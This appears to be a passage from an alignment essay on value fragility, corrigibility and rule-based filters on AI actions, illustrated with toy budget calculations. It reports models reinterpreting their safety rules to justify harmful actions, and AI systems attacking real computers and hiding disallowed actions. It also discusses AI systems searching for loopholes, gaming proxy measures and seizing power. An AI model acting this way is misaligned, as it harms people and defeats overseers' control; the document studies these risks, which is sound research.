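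In their example of a system that recommends online content, the person cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the goal included only revenue and engagement, total utility rose at first, so a developer who checked early would have seen an improvement, but it then levelled off and fell. Every other pair of attributes also led to a loss in the end.

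The number of attributes doesn't determine how much value is lost by omitting one. With 100 goods, a budget of 1,000 and each good valued at the square root of its quantity, ignoring one good loses only 0.5 per cent of the total value. If each is valued at the logarithm of its quantity, the loss is still unlimited. A long list of human values can therefore be an easier target than a list of three, if most items on the long list can substitute for one another and the three can't. Even if small updates did show that values have few dimensions, the worry about missing one would remain.

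### Whether small errors in values matter

The best-known statement of the worry is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). One of its examples is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom. Such a mind might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever, which people would regard as the loss of almost everything worthwhile. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

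An opposing hypothesis is that values are robust to small errors, so a goal that is nearly right produces a future that is nearly as good. The budget example gives this some support. Suppose the system gives the third good too little weight instead of ignoring it. The table shows how large a budget, divided evenly, would produce the same value as the system's division of 30.

| Weight on the third good | Equivalent budget, square roots | Equivalent budget, logarithms |
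|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 30 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 29.9 | 29.96 |
| 0.1 | 21.9 | 19.9 |
| 0.01 | 20.2 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |

A 10 per cent error in the weight causes almost no loss in either case, even though the system optimises its goal perfectly. Even with logarithms, a weight ten times too small leaves the equivalent of about two-thirds of the budget. The loss becomes extreme only when the weight is close to zero. The optimist therefore has a good reply to the claim that aligned values must be exactly right, provided the goal mentions everything essential and describes each item correctly.

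Differences between people give another reason to doubt extreme fragility. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, points out that the usual theoretical arguments for fragility apply to people as well as machines. If they are right, one person's ideal future would be nearly worthless to another whose values differ slightly. Anyone who finds this implausible has to explain why AI systems are different. Carlsmith grants that they differ from people much more than people differ from one another, which would be one explanation.

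In a more recent comment, which Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky argues that current methods are unlikely to produce even a nearly complete list of values with one item missing. He expects instead that a system will learn some terms of its goal roughly right for the training cases, but that "their max outside the training distribution is way different" from what its developers hoped.

In the budget example, this would be like giving the third good its full weight but measuring it wrongly. Suppose the good is friendship, and the system measures it by how often people say they have friends. In ordinary conditions, people say this when it is true, so the measure passes every test. But a system with enough power might find it easier to make people say they have friends than to help them make friends. It could spend all 10 units meant for friendship on this and produce none. With square roots, the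 result would be worth 6.32, less than the 7.75 from ignoring friendship, because a third of the budget is wasted. With logarithms, the loss would again be unlimited. The robustness in the table doesn't cover this kind of error, because it assumes that the system has the right concepts and only weighs them wrongly.

Pretraining on human writing makes it more likely that a system has nearly the right concept of friendship. But recognising examples of a concept is easier than finding its most extreme case. As Carlsmith notes, image classifiers can recognise new photographs of cats reliably enough to be useful, although people can construct images that fool them. The image that a classifier rates as most cat-like might not look like a cat. Similarly, a model's good judgement of ordinary moral cases is weaker evidence about what it would do if it tried to maximise what it calls good.

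### Aiming at something narrower than human values

A system doesn't need exactly the right values if it never takes control of the future. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals could produce a nearly worthless world, but proposes aiming instead for systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, preventing people from changing the systems' goals or taking over the world. Many writers call a system "corrigible" if it accepts being shut down and having its goals changed.

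The proposed rule applies to actions, not to the state of the world they bring about. A system with a rule against lying checks whether a statement would be a lie, rather than trying to minimise the total number of lies in the world, which might require telling some. Such a rule filters actions, so it must sort them correctly but doesn't need to rank every possible future.

Carlsmith argues that such a filter tolerates more error. For example, a system might care about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some strange cases. This system could still refuse to lie in every dangerous situation it meets, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty might both be trustworthy. Carlsmith has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures, but no comparable argument that a slightly wrong rule against seizing power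 usually leads a system to seize it.

How much error the filter can tolerate depends on whether the system searches for ways around it. A rule that misses one harmful plan in 10,000 will nearly always work if such plans come up only occasionally, but a system with a strong reason to seize power could keep searching until it found one the rule allows. Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for the proposal. The other is how much weight to give the rule. A system might override a weak rule when the stakes are high, while an overly strong rule could make the system too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, for which developers can still restrict the dangerous options.

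In Li, Wichers and colleagues' experiments on fictional dilemmas, some models found ways around their rules. After training on documents that stated five rules without explanation, one 32-billion-parameter model reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of cases. The figure was 12 per cent when the rules were more detailed, and 2 per cent when the documents explained the values behind the original five. So a short list of rules may be enough only if the system also learns a good deal about why people want them.

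Correction can reduce what the goal has to contain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a machine can reach the best possible state using goals that include only two attributes at a time, if a person keeps updating the goal and the machine leaves all other attributes unchanged. In the earlier example of three goods with square roots, suppose the world starts with 20 units of one good, 8 of another and 2 of the third. The person asks the machine to improve the balance between the most and least plentiful goods, which gives 11, 8 and 11. Next the person chooses the good with 8 and one of those with 11, and the machine evens them out at 9.5 each. Further rounds, each involving only two goods, bring all three towards 10, the best split.

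This is the best case for a target with few constraints, and it doesn't depend on human values being simple. The person still has to notice which of the three goods is scarce, so the full list of values matters as much as before, but the machine doesn't need to have it. The machine has to hold everything else fixed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider difficult when nobody can list what that includes. It also must not interfere with the person's ability to change the goal.

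Premise 3 is easier to defend with this narrower target, because the rule against helping with harmful requests is also a rule about actions. But the evidence would have to come from cases where breaking the rule would help the system complete its task, and refusal tests don't usually create such cases. The fictional dilemmas do. By combining explanatory documents with fine-tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues reduced misconduct in these dilemmas from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Lindsey reports that, outside such tests, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents show that developers can't yet rely on current training to meet even the narrower target.
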